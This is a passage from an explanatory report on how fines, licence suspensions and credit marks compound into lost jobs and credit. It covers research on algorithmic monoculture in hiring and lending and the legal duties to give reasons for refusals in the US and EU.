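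This is strong evidence that a larger fine has little effect on the average convicted person's pay, but weaker evidence about the effect of losing a licence. Most people in the study did not lose a licence because of the increase. If 10 per cent did, and each of them earned 20 per cent less as a result, average earnings would fall by 2 per cent. The study could rule out only losses greater than 2.3 per cent. Everyone in it also had a conviction, which already harms job prospects, so a fine may do less further harm.

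Mughan and Carroll (2021), in *Escaping the long arm of the law*, isolated the effect of the suspension itself by using a quirk of the rules in Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis. Tickets there give drivers 60 days to pay, but the court has licences suspended automatically after 72 days, a deadline it does not advertise. Clerks sometimes record a payment a day or more after it arrives. As a result, about half of the drivers whose payments were recorded on days 73 to 75 had paid just in time and kept their licences. The rest had just missed the deadline, and chance largely decided which group a driver was in.

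Across all these drivers, a suspension did not clearly change the chance of another ticket within two years. But it made Black drivers 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to get another ticket and white drivers about 3 points less likely, though the evidence for the decrease is weak. Mughan and Carroll found no difference between the groups in risky driving, signs of financial responsibility or how soon they regained their licences. They concluded that both groups probably drove more carefully, but that police stop Black drivers more often and so discover more suspensions. They could not rule out that officers were also less lenient with Black drivers after a stop. If policing explains the gap, changing the court's software alone would not remove it.

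Getting out of this loop costs more each time it repeats. Marion County drivers owed a reinstatement fee of $250 to $1,000 on top of the ticket. In an Ohio survey that Fed Communities describes, 64 per cent of people with debt-related suspensions said that clearing them would cost more than $1,000. *Debt-Based License Suspensions* reports more extreme figures, with original debts of $30 to $800 growing to totals of $200 to $9,000. Its sample included only people whom police had arrested over unpaid fines or missed court dates, so most suspended drivers probably owe less.

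### From a fine to a damaged credit record

The most detailed evidence on what happens to a household after a fine comes from the economist Steven Mello's *Fines and Financial Wellbeing* (2024), which linked Florida speeding tickets from 2011 to 2015 with the credit reports of 525,646 drivers. Drivers who get tickets may differ from those who do not, so Mello compared people who had just received one with people who would receive one later. The two groups' finances had moved in parallel before the first group got their tickets.

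The fines averaged $195. With court fees, higher insurance premiums and later tickets, the total cost was about $315 over 18 months. Unpaid bills with collection agencies rose by about $34 per driver. These were mostly medical and utility bills, since the agencies that collect traffic fines apparently do not report them to credit bureaus. The increase was about $15 for drivers with at least $200 of unused credit on their cards and $44 for other drivers.

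An average of $34 could mean that a few people left large bills unpaid or that many left small ones. Mello estimated that the fine raised each driver's unpaid bills by at most about $89. If so, at least 38 per cent of drivers (34/89) must have missed another bill to pay for the ticket. If the increase could be as large as the full $315, the minimum would be only 11 per cent. Survey answers also suggest that some people leave other bills unpaid to pay fines and fees. The Tax Policy Center found that 14 per cent had done so, while 21 per cent had drawn on savings and 16 per cent had added to credit card debt.

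Three years after the ticket, drivers' credit scores were 2.6 points lower on average and their borrowing limits about $330 lower. The share who appeared in the payroll records of a group of large employers that pay above-average wages was also 1.2 percentage points lower, compared with a usual level of 15 per cent. Those employers account for only a fifth to a quarter of Florida's jobs, so someone missing from the records may work elsewhere. Mello roughly estimates that 0.4 per cent of drivers ended up without any job and that average earnings fell by about $300 a year.

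Among drivers who had drawn steady pay from those employers before the ticket, the lower-earning half built up an extra $82 in unpaid bills and became less likely to keep such a job. Mello detected no change in the higher-earning half.

Lost licences explain little of this. At most 8 per cent of the drivers faced suspension for not paying, and the effects were just as large among those who certainly paid. The damage seems to have come from the expense itself. Groups of drivers that lost more car loans went on to lose more of these jobs, so Mello suggests that weaker credit may have made it harder to keep a car.

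Mello's findings largely fit with those of Finlay and colleagues, despite seeming to contradict them. A loss of $300 a year is just within the range that the nine-experiment study could not rule out. Mello's drivers also had no criminal conviction from the ticket, so they had more to lose from a damaged credit record.

The same data also link lost jobs to unpaid debt. People who left the payroll records went on to have more unpaid bills, but the bills took many months to appear on their credit reports. An agency that looks for harm three months after a wrong suspension would therefore miss most of it. The effect of lost work on debt was weak on average. Mello calculated that the fall in earnings after a ticket would add about $5 to unpaid bills, on top of the original $34. If each further round added the same fraction of the one before, the total would settle at about $40.

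### From a credit record to borrowing, housing and work

Researchers measure the effects of a bad credit record by studying what happens when the law or a credit bureau removes it. The mark disappears on a fixed date, while the person's past behaviour stays the same.

*Bad Credit, No Problem* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) compares people who went through two kinds of US bankruptcy. In Chapter 13, the debtor repays part of the debt over three to five years, and credit bureaus remove the record, or flag, after seven years. In Chapter 7, the debtor gives up some property instead, and the flag stays for ten years. The researchers compared the two groups around the seventh year, when only the Chapter 13 flags disappeared, using about 300,000 credit files and the tax records of 3.5 million people.

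Removing a flag raised people's credit scores by 9 points at once. It also raised the share with a mortgage by 2 percentage points after one year, and card limits by $1,328, or almost half, after three years. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, found similar increases in card limits and balances among 246,000 people, including some whose flags recorded debts that lenders had written off.

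Three years after removal, employment was only about 0.2 percentage points higher, and the data ruled out a gain of more than 0.4 points. Earnings had risen by at most 0.4 per cent. There was also no clear effect on employment in the 11 states that restricted employers' use of credit checks.

Unlike the Americans, who lost mainly credit, Swedes with a bad credit mark lost mainly wages. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, studied people who had defaulted on pawnshop loans, after a policy change shortened how long defaults stayed on credit reports. One extra year with the bad mark reduced employment by 3 percentage points, wages by about $1,000, and borrowing by only a quarter as much as wages.

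Dobbie and colleagues attribute the difference to how common financial trouble is in each country. In 2008 fewer than 1 per cent of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, and a similar share were behind on other loans. In the United States in 2007, about 21 per cent of households were late on debt payments. A Swedish employer who sees a default may conclude that the applicant is an exceptional risk, while an American employer who rejected everyone with payment problems would lose perhaps a fifth of the applicants.

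They also tested whether a bankruptcy flag is useful to employers. For a few years after a flag was removed, the researchers could still see it in their data, but new lenders and employers could not. Among people with similar scores who had never gone bankrupt, 19.3 per cent fell behind on a credit card. The rate was 5.2 percentage points higher for people with hidden flags. But they were almost exactly as likely as the comparison group to be in the same job three years later, so a US employer who ignored the flag would have lost little.

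The age of the marks may also matter. The American marks were seven years old, and bankruptcy had already cancelled most of the debts behind them. The Swedish defaults were more recent. Dobbie and colleagues acknowledge that their results are less informative about new marks or other kinds of default. Neither study closely matches the case of someone like the courier, who has just missed a payment, so the American result does not establish that her job prospects are safe.

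The evidence on housing concerns buyers more than tenants. Mortgages increased after flags were removed, and Mello found that home ownership fell slightly after a speeding fine. Landlords also use credit reports, but none of these studies measured how many tenants landlords turned away. For renters, the evidence of this link is mainly individual complaints, such as those about tenant-screening errors.

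### Losing the means to contest

There is evidence that challenging a decision costs money and that many people do not use the exemptions available to them. However, no study described here measures whether losing money or a licence makes people less likely to challenge a decision.

According to Mello, a Florida driver who contests a speeding ticket has to attend court during working hours and usually faces a fee of about $75, although courts sometimes waive it. For a driver without savings, that is a large extra sum to risk over a $195 fine. Juan Carlos Ochoa lost his job because of an E-Verify error and then had to pay for a new citizenship certificate.

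North Carolina lets people who cannot pay ask a court for a waiver, but Gassman-Pines and colleagues describe the rules as confusing and underused. In 2018 drivers sued the state's licensing agency, arguing that it did not tell people enough about waivers. The 2022 settlement required the agency to mention the waiver in its suspension notices, provide the forms on request and pay for a legal organisation to help drivers. In Texas, about 430,000 people could have applied for a restricted licence to drive to work or school but did not have one.

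Waiver use may be low because some people never learn that a waiver exists, while others cannot spare the time or do not expect to win. Only some of these reasons involve compounding, since a driver who never heard of the waiver would have missed it even with a job and savings.

Finlay and colleagues describe an experiment in Oklahoma County in which researchers paid off an average of $3,000 in court debt for randomly chosen people convicted of misdemeanours. Those who still owed money had more trouble with debt collectors, and their debt kept them under court supervision for longer. The experiment did not test whether debt stopped anyone from appealing.

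### Following one person through the chain

None of these studies follows the same people from a lost licence through a lost job, unpaid debts and refused credit to an attempted appeal. Mello's comes closest, because it tracks the same drivers across fines, unpaid bills, credit scores, borrowing limits and some of their jobs. But it starts with a fine rather than a lost licence, identifies suspensions only roughly from court records, and doesn't cover rental applications or appeals to the licensing agency. The accounts that do cover a whole chain, such as Ochoa's, describe individuals, and reporters and advocates tend to choose the worst cases.

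Researchers have used large samples and sound comparisons to measure how fines affect unpaid bills and credit scores, and how bad credit records affect borrowing. The effect of suspension on jobs is plausible but much less certain. The effect of credit records on jobs seems to depend on the country and perhaps on the age of the record.

The measured effects are all far smaller than the tenfold rise in the three-service model. Florida's speeding fines, for example, made a new default in the following year about 5 per cent more likely. If losing one service raised the loss rate of the others by even 10 per cent, from 1 to 1.1 per cent a month, the woman in the model would lack all three only about 0.05 per cent of the time. But a $195 fine is a much smaller shock than losing a licence or a bank account, and averages can hide severe effects on a few people with no savings.

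Researchers could use Marion County's hidden deadline to study the whole chain. They could link the drivers who just missed it, and those who just met it, to payroll, credit and court records for the following three years. This would show how many in each group lost a job, fell behind on bills or asked a court for relief, and in what order.

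## When many organisations use the same model

A damaged credit record can stop someone from borrowing even if nobody has put them on a list. Suppose the courier's missed payment lowers her credit score to 610, and she applies to three lenders for a car loan. Each lender refuses anyone who scores below 620. None of them knows what the others decided, but all three refuse her because they bought the same score.

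This is systemic rejection, in which every organisation a person applies to refuses them. It can also happen when organisations buy models from the same vendor, or train their own on the same past cases. Researchers call this dependence on the same or similar software algorithmic monoculture. Unlike a refusal based on a shared database of suspects or debtors, this kind of rejection may leave the courier with nothing to correct, because her file could be accurate.

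### Measuring systemic rejection

Some people have bad luck everywhere, so counting them does not reveal whether shared software is responsible. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compare the observed rate with the rate that independent decisions would produce:

ratio = share of people whom every organisation refuses ÷ (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

Each *r* is the share of applicants that one organisation refuses, and *k* is the number of organisations. The formula assumes that everyone applies to all of them. The ratio would be 1 if the organisations decided independently, and a higher ratio means that refusals fall on the same people more often than they would in that case.

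Suppose the same people apply to three lenders, and each lender refuses 20 per cent of them. If the lenders decide independently, 0.8 per cent of applicants (0.2³) get no loan. If they use identical models, they all refuse the same 20 per cent, which is 25 times as many people. Out of 10,000 applicants, 2,000 go without a loan instead of 80. An inspector who examined one lender at a time would notice no difference, because each lender refuses 20 per cent in both cases.

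The highest possible ratio depends on the share of people each organisation refuses. If each lender refused half its applicants, identical models would produce a ratio of only 4 (50/12.5), even though half of all applicants would get no loan. An auditor should therefore report the share of people affected as well as the ratio.

The ratio can be high even when the lenders share nothing. Suppose 10 per cent of applicants have no income, so every lender refuses them, and each lender independently refuses one in nine of the rest. Each lender then refuses 20 per cent of applicants overall, about 10.1 per cent of applicants get no loan, and the ratio is about 13. To isolate the effect of shared software, an auditor has to compare people with similar finances.

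Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether shared training data makes models fail the same people. Using 1,000 German loan contracts, they trained one model to predict whether a loan was good or bad and another to predict whether it exceeded a certain amount. Sometimes both models learned from the same contracts, and sometimes from different ones. The models that shared contracts were more often wrong about the same people, although the overall error rates were nearly identical. The same pattern held in two other datasets, with some exceptions.

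Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. In a test on photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one did, contrary to what the researchers expected. In US census data, errors clustered on particular individuals much more than on racial groups. An audit that only compares groups could therefore miss people whom every model gets wrong.

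### The 2026 hiring study

The best evidence from software in use concerns jobs, not credit. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that sells hiring software. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 42 per cent of applicants do not get a recommendation. People can play the games only once every 330 days, so one session can affect their applications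 to many employers.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendations. If each position had independently rejected the average 42 per cent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent (0.418⁴). The study's own baseline is more careful because it uses each position's actual rejection rate. It estimates how often every applicant would be rejected if a different person were chosen at random for each position. The observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications, and the overall difference was far too large to be due to chance.

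Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendation. This widely quoted figure represents only about 21 people. Another 84 per cent of all applicants applied to just one position, so their results could not show a pattern across applications. Employers sometimes shared exactly the same model, but very few people applied to two employers that did. Most of the excess therefore came from different models that scored the same game results in similar ways.

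For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The researchers treated applications with the same name and certain other traits as coming from one person. These applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as would be expected if the companies decided independently. Among those with two applications, for instance, 58.2 per cent were rejected by both companies, compared with an expected 57.7 per cent.

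Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability and even unconnected employers should agree about some of them. Bommasani's team had no separate measure of ability, so they could not tell how much of the excess came from the shared vendor. They also did not know whom the employers hired, though they believe that employers rejected most people pymetrics did not recommend.

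The data also showed wider racial gaps in some positions than in the overall figures. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. That gap is within the four-fifths rule, under which US regulators may investigate if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. But about 11 per cent of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black people.

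The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models to find out whether anyone would be rejected by all of them. All 939 people for whom it produced results were recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11 per cent. A recommendation only passed an applicant on to a human recruiter. Nobody can apply to every position, because the jobs are in different cities and occupations, so the researchers also ran a narrower simulation in which people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had really chosen. People needed to make 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

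### Evidence from lending

No equivalent study of credit appears to exist, although lenders have much in common. US banks usually check a mortgage applicant's file at all the major credit bureaus. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) reports that most US mortgages also go through government-related programmes, whose automated underwriting systems assess applications against common guidelines. But lenders do not always follow these systems' recommendations, and many add stricter rules of their own. These rules make lenders less alike, but only by refusing people the shared systems would have accepted.

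The closest evidence comes from *Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2024), which studied 3.26 million US mortgage applications from 2001 to 2013. It used the number of recent credit checks to estimate how many lenders each person had tried. People who had tried more lenders were less likely to be approved, even though credit bureaus do not show lenders a borrower's other recent applications.

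A calculation using approval rates from one of the paper's illustrations shows how this can happen. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants are good risks and the rest are poor risks, and each lender approves 95 per cent of the good risks and 5 per cent of the poor ones. The first lender approves 68 per cent of applicants. Only 11 per cent of the people it refuses are good risks, so a second lender approves just 15 per cent of the people the first refused. The second lender reaches a similar view from similar evidence, without knowing about the first refusal.

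This explanation does not require any lender to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also found that borrowers who had tried more lenders were more likely to default later, even among people with similar credit scores and debts. Their results are therefore good evidence that refusals are connected, but not that shared scores shut out people who would have repaid. They did not calculate how many people were refused by every lender, and their model assumes that everyone who keeps looking eventually gets a loan.

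Freddie Mac (2022), a government-backed company that buys mortgages, surveyed 1,531 people whose applications a lender had denied in the previous four years. Those who later succeeded were more likely to have had missing documents or a problem with the property's valuation. Those who had not succeeded more often mentioned low credit scores, bad credit histories or the cost of a deposit. This suggests that refusals over credit or deposits tend to last longer. A low score, unlike a missing document, also affects the next application. However, the survey relied on people's memories of why lenders had refused them, and a low score may also reflect a real risk.

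Counts of refusals leave out people who have stopped applying. In a New York Fed survey from February 2025, 8.5 per cent of respondents said they had needed credit but had not applied because they expected to be refused (Fortune, 2025). That was the highest share since the survey began in 2013. Other borrowers accept an expensive loan because they doubt anyone else will approve them.

A regulator could measure systemic rejection in lending by linking each person's applications across lenders. It would then take people with similar incomes, debts and repayment histories, and compare the share refused by every lender they applied to with the share expected if lenders decided independently. If it also knew which lenders used the same score or vendor, it could check whether those lenders refused the same people more often than other lenders did.

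### Whether systemic rejection is unfair

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that systemic rejection is unfair even when the software is highly accurate overall. A model that is right about 95 per cent of people still misjudges the rest. If lenders make different mistakes, a person wrongly refused by one can try another. If they all use the same model, they all wrongly refuse the same people. Creel and Hellman proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending.

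It is harder to explain what is unfair when every refusal is correct. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) offers one answer, based on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. It describes an imaginary society where only warriors live well, and a test at sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if every child had the same training and the test were perfectly accurate, someone with a talent for writing or carpentry would have no way to live well. For Fishkin, a bottleneck is severe if it affects many opportunities and strictly controls access to them. A credit score could therefore predict default well and still have too much influence if lenders, landlords and employers all relied on it.

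Creel has since argued that people whom every organisation rejects could reasonably object to a system if a cheap and workable alternative would reduce systemic rejection. An alternative that only moved the rejection to other people would not count.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) replies that varied models may also leave someone rejected everywhere. Suppose three people apply to two firms with one job each. If both firms rank them Ali, Beth and Carl, the first hires Ali, the second hires Beth, and Carl is left without a job. If the firms rank them differently, Beth may be left without a job instead. When the number of jobs is fixed, using different models can change who misses out but not how many people do.

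The two also dispute the claim that varied models are fairer because they give more people a chance. Candidates differ in merit, so fairness may not require giving a weaker candidate a chance at a stronger one's expense. A single model also makes discrimination easier to find, because an investigator has only one ranking to examine.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied models would leave fewer people out if each organisation took everyone above a fixed score. They consider that assumption unrealistic for hiring, because it implies that varied models would create more jobs. They extend their argument to lending because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

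Their argument is less convincing for loans than for jobs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the three lenders in the earlier example. If the lenders have enough money for only 800 loans between them, 200 people will not get one, whichever models the lenders use. If the lenders have enough money to approve everyone who passes their tests, identical models leave out 200 people and independent ones leave out 8. US mortgage lenders are often closer to the second situation, because they can sell loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac instead of tying up their own money. Bank accounts are an even clearer example, because a bank does not have a fixed number to give out.

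But leaving out only 8 people may not be desirable or sustainable. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants could not repay, nearly all of them would eventually find a lender that misjudged them. Lenders would lose money and tighten their rules or charge everyone more. The case for varied models is strongest when they help people who would have repaid get credit, and nobody has measured how many such people shared credit models exclude.

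Hedden and Raghavan find another objection to shared models more persuasive. A lender learns whether someone will repay only by lending to them. If every lender refuses the same kind of borrower, none collects the evidence that could prove the model wrong. In simulations of a similar problem, Hedden and Raghavan found that several groups learning separately identified the better of two options more often than one group that pooled everything it learned.

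### Using different models

Organisations can often choose a different model without losing accuracy. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites estimates from a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. For 44 per cent of people in the test data, the prediction depended on which of several similarly accurate linear models the researchers chose. With decision trees, another kind of model, the figure was 69 per cent.

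In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that used language models to rank CVs. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If ten employers chose independently at random, about 6 per cent of applicants (0.75¹⁰) would get no interview. If all ten used one model and so produced the same ranking, 75 per cent would get none. When employers used various models from one company, somewhat more applicants got no interview than when employers picked models at random, but the difference was small compared with the effect of everyone using the same model.

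Using different models does not correct an error in the data they share. If the credit bureau's file on the courier still shows the $400 debt that belongs to the other Anna Berg, every model that uses the file will start with the same error. A lender that also looked at her rent payments or bank transactions would have some independent evidence.

Another option is to combine several models into one that averages their scores. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, this selected better candidates than either separate models or an ordinary shared one. It should exclude fewer people because of a single model's quirks, but anyone the combined model wrongly rejects still has nowhere else to go. It also costs more, because someone has to collect the data for every model.

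### Randomising close decisions

Creel prefers that each organisation randomise some of its own decisions. Suppose a lender normally refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10 per cent. It could instead approve everyone below 9 per cent, refuse everyone above 11 per cent, and approve a random half of those in between. If three lenders did this independently, an applicant at 10.5 per cent would face a 12.5 per cent chance of refusal by all three (0.5³), instead of certain refusal. An applicant at 9.5 per cent, whom all three would previously have approved, would run the same risk.

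The exchange costs lenders little if their models can barely distinguish 9.5 per cent from 10.5. It also lets them see how people just above the old limit repay. But each lender has to make its own draw, because a vendor that drew once for all its clients would recreate the original problem. Each lender should also keep the result for a set period, or applicants could reapply until they won.

Randomisation does not help people well outside the band, such as someone with a 5 per cent risk whose file makes it look like 30 per cent. It may also be hard to defend to someone who loses the draw. US credit law requires lenders to justify refusals, partly to prevent arbitrary ones.

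### A second look after repeated refusals

A more targeted remedy is to re-examine the applications of people whom several organisations have refused. No single lender can identify these people, but a vendor that serves many clients could count refusals across them, as the researchers did with the pymetrics data. The vendor would have to keep that count out of its clients' models, because a lender could easily refuse someone on learning that four others had.

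The second look also needs evidence that the shared model did not use. A reviewer who sees only the courier's score of 610 has no reason to disagree with the three lenders, but twelve months of rent receipts might provide one. The Freddie Mac survey suggests that incomplete paperwork is the easiest problem to fix, and 78 per cent of those who later succeeded said they had gone back to the same lender. People with low scores would need a fuller assessment.

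Lenders could test this remedy by giving the second look to a random half of the people whom at least three of them had refused. They could then compare how many people in each half got a loan within a year, and check whether borrowers approved on a second look repaid as often as those the lenders had narrowly accepted.

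## Giving notice and reasons

An applicant who wants a second look at a refused loan can only choose useful evidence if she knows what counted against her. Anyone who wants to contest a cut-off needs to know five things:

- that it has happened, and when it took effect
- which record caused it
- which organisation holds that record
- what would change the result
- the deadline for an appeal

A person needs the second item to tell a false match from a wrong entry. Without the third, they may spend weeks complaining to a lender or airline that cannot correct the record.

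### Two notices for one refusal

Suppose in June one of the three lenders refuses the courier a car loan because her score of 610 is below its minimum of 620. Her credit file still contains the other Anna Berg's $400 debt and the payment the courier herself missed. The table compares two letters the lender could send.

| What she needs to know | Poor notice | Good notice |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "We are unable to help you at this time" | The lender refused her application on 3 June |
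| Which record caused it | "Our credit standards" | An unpaid $400 debt to the state and a payment missed in May |
| Who holds the record | Nothing | The bureau's name, address and telephone number |
| What would change the result | Nothing | Her score would have been about 645 without the $400 debt |
| Deadline | Nothing | She has 60 days to request a free credit report, and the lender will reconsider until 1 September |

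With the poor notice, the courier cannot tell whether the lender has made a final decision, and she may keep applying to other lenders that use the same score. With the good notice, she sees a debt she never owed and can dispute it with the bureau that day. She also learns that the missed payment alone would not have led the lender to refuse her, so she doesn't have to wait for it to drop off her file.

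A lender could also have told her that a larger deposit would have got the loan approved. That might help her get a car, but the false debt would stay in her file, where the next lender would see it. To contest a decision, a person needs to know which facts in the record led to it, even if changing something else is the easiest way to get the loan.

### Reasons under US credit law

Two US laws together require most of what is in the good notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender generally must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason, so the poor notice would violate the regulation.

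If the decision relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the bureau, disclose any score it used and the main factors behind it, and tell the applicant about the right to a free report and to dispute errors. This duty also applies to employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who uses such a report against someone (CFPB circular, Federal Register, 2024). It would not cover the insurer that cancelled the courier's policy, because that insurer got its information directly from the licensing agency. State insurance law would usually require a notice instead.

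Neither law requires the lender to work out what would have changed the result. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's residence was too long or too short. A lender could therefore comply by giving the courier "collection action or judgment" as the reason. She would have to order her credit report to find out which debt was involved.

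The commentary also suggests how to choose which reasons to give when a decision is based on a score. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. The figures in the table are invented.

| Factor | Courier's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts | 110 | 140 | −30 |
| Missed payments | 135 | 150 | −15 |
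| Length of credit history | 185 | 170 | +15 |
| Use of card limits | 180 | 162 | +18 |
| Total | 610 | 622 | −12 |

The largest shortfalls, unpaid debts and missed payments, become the stated reasons. This is simple when each factor has its own points, but harder with a learned model, in which the effect of one fact may depend on others and the same fact may enter several times. Suppose the model has separate inputs for the number of unpaid debts, the total owed and the months since the latest debt, and each lowers the courier's score by 10 points. The missed payment lowers it by 15, so it ranks above each of those inputs, although the false debt lowers the score by 30 in total. A lender that reported only the largest input would leave out the debt that decided the case.

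JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month* describes CFPB examinations of car lenders, some of which used scoring models with more than a thousand inputs. The examiners found that the lenders had not checked whether their method of selecting reasons for refusal gave accurate results. An auditor can check this by taking a sample of refused applications, removing the stated problem from each and running the model again. If the score barely changes, the applicant was given the wrong reason.

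### The current federal position on complex models

The duty to give reasons still applies when a machine-learning model makes the decision, although the CFPB has withdrawn its clearest statement of that rule. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders that could not identify why they had refused someone because their algorithms were so complex. The bureau said that a lender cannot excuse a missing explanation by pointing to technology that is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022).

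The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page records that the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. The same mass withdrawal removed its opinion on name-only matching. The bureau's general reason was that its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance. The act and Regulation B, which the circular interpreted, remain in force. An applicant can still demand specific reasons, but can no longer cite the circular as the regulator's current view.

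The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns notices of refusal. According to the bureau, as cited by GAO, the rule adds no new information-collection requirements. However, one of the changes ends liability under the regulation for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. Applicants who learn from their notices that a model relies on a neutral factor with this effect can therefore do less with that information than before.

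A July 2026 trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), gives a different account. It describes a "Circular 2026-03", issued in May 2026, with the same message as the 2022 circular. Liput may have confused the two, because their numbers and subjects are so similar. A lender's duty is the same either way, because it comes from the act and the regulation.

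### The EU right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what that means in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

A phone company refused a contract to a woman in Austria, known in court as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. It claimed that any further information was protected as a trade secret.

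In October 2019 an Austrian court decided that the company had not explained enough. CK then asked Vienna's city authorities to enforce the decision, but they refused, although the company had given her nothing more. She went to another court, where an expert advised that she should receive her data, the formula, the value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers, so she could verify the explanation.

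The CJEU disagreed about what she needed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not satisfy the duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, much as the courier could see from the good notice that her score would have been 645 without the debt. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that led to her refusal.

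The CJEU held that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

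This gives people in CK's position a way to challenge an unsupported claim of secrecy, but the process can be slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court first decided in her favour. An authority that had already examined a scoring model could reuse much of that work in later complaints, but would still have to weigh each case separately.

The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender might argue that the scoring company only supplied a number, while the scoring company might argue that the lender made the decision. The CJEU closed most of this loophole in an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly"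 on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

US law entitles the courier to reasons even if a loan officer refused her without using a computer, and the lender has to contact her first. In the EU, companies must give people some information in advance, but the individual explanation that CK wanted usually comes only on request. That explanation can go further than a short list of factors, however, and the GDPR links it to a right to human intervention.

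### Reports that banks must keep secret

US banks must report certain suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. Federal law forbids a bank to tell the customer about a suspicious-activity report or disclose anything that would reveal its existence. Someone who learned of a report might move the money or destroy records before investigators acted. Secrecy also protects innocent customers' reputations, because a report records only a suspicion.

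The prohibition covers the report itself, so the bank has some room to discuss the facts behind it. It might be able to tell a shopkeeper that her cash deposits did not fit the business she described when she opened the account. But wrongly disclosing a report is a crime, so staff are safest saying nothing, and the bank gains little from explaining itself to a customer it is about to lose.

US regulators had made clear that banks may explain account closures as long as they do not reveal a report. In *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (September 2026) argued that banks should have to give an explanation within that limit. If explaining is voluntary, customers depend on the bank's goodwill, and a bank that explains more than its rivals takes on more legal risk.

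Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, says Bank of America suddenly closed his business account with about $50,000 in it, and that the money was still frozen 18 months later (Place, 2026, *Frozen or stolen?*). He is suing for its return and for protections for other customers. A customer in this position needs the bank to explain both why it closed the account and why it is holding the balance, and to give a date by which it will release the money or review the freeze.

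The main objection to compulsory explanations is that criminals would learn which behaviour attracts attention. A launderer who hears that a bank flagged four cash deposits of $9,500 will choose different amounts next time. Banks might also respond with standard phrases such as "outside our risk appetite", which would comply with a weak rule without helping anyone.

A rule requiring banks to explain every account closure could also hide the existence of reports better than explaining only some closures. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts in a year and has filed reports on 300 of those customers. If it explains only the other 700 closures, customers who receive no explanation can infer that a report exists. If it explains all 1,000 in wording that does not depend on whether a report exists, a customer can infer only a 30 per cent chance of a report, the same as if the bank had explained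 none.

A workable rule could therefore require the bank to tell the customer the general type of concern and which documents would answer it, without revealing the detection threshold. The shopkeeper could respond to "cash deposits that do not fit your stated business" with till records and invoices. In the few cases where even this explanation would do serious damage, the bank could ask an investigator for permission to delay it.

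### Watchlists and unclassified summaries

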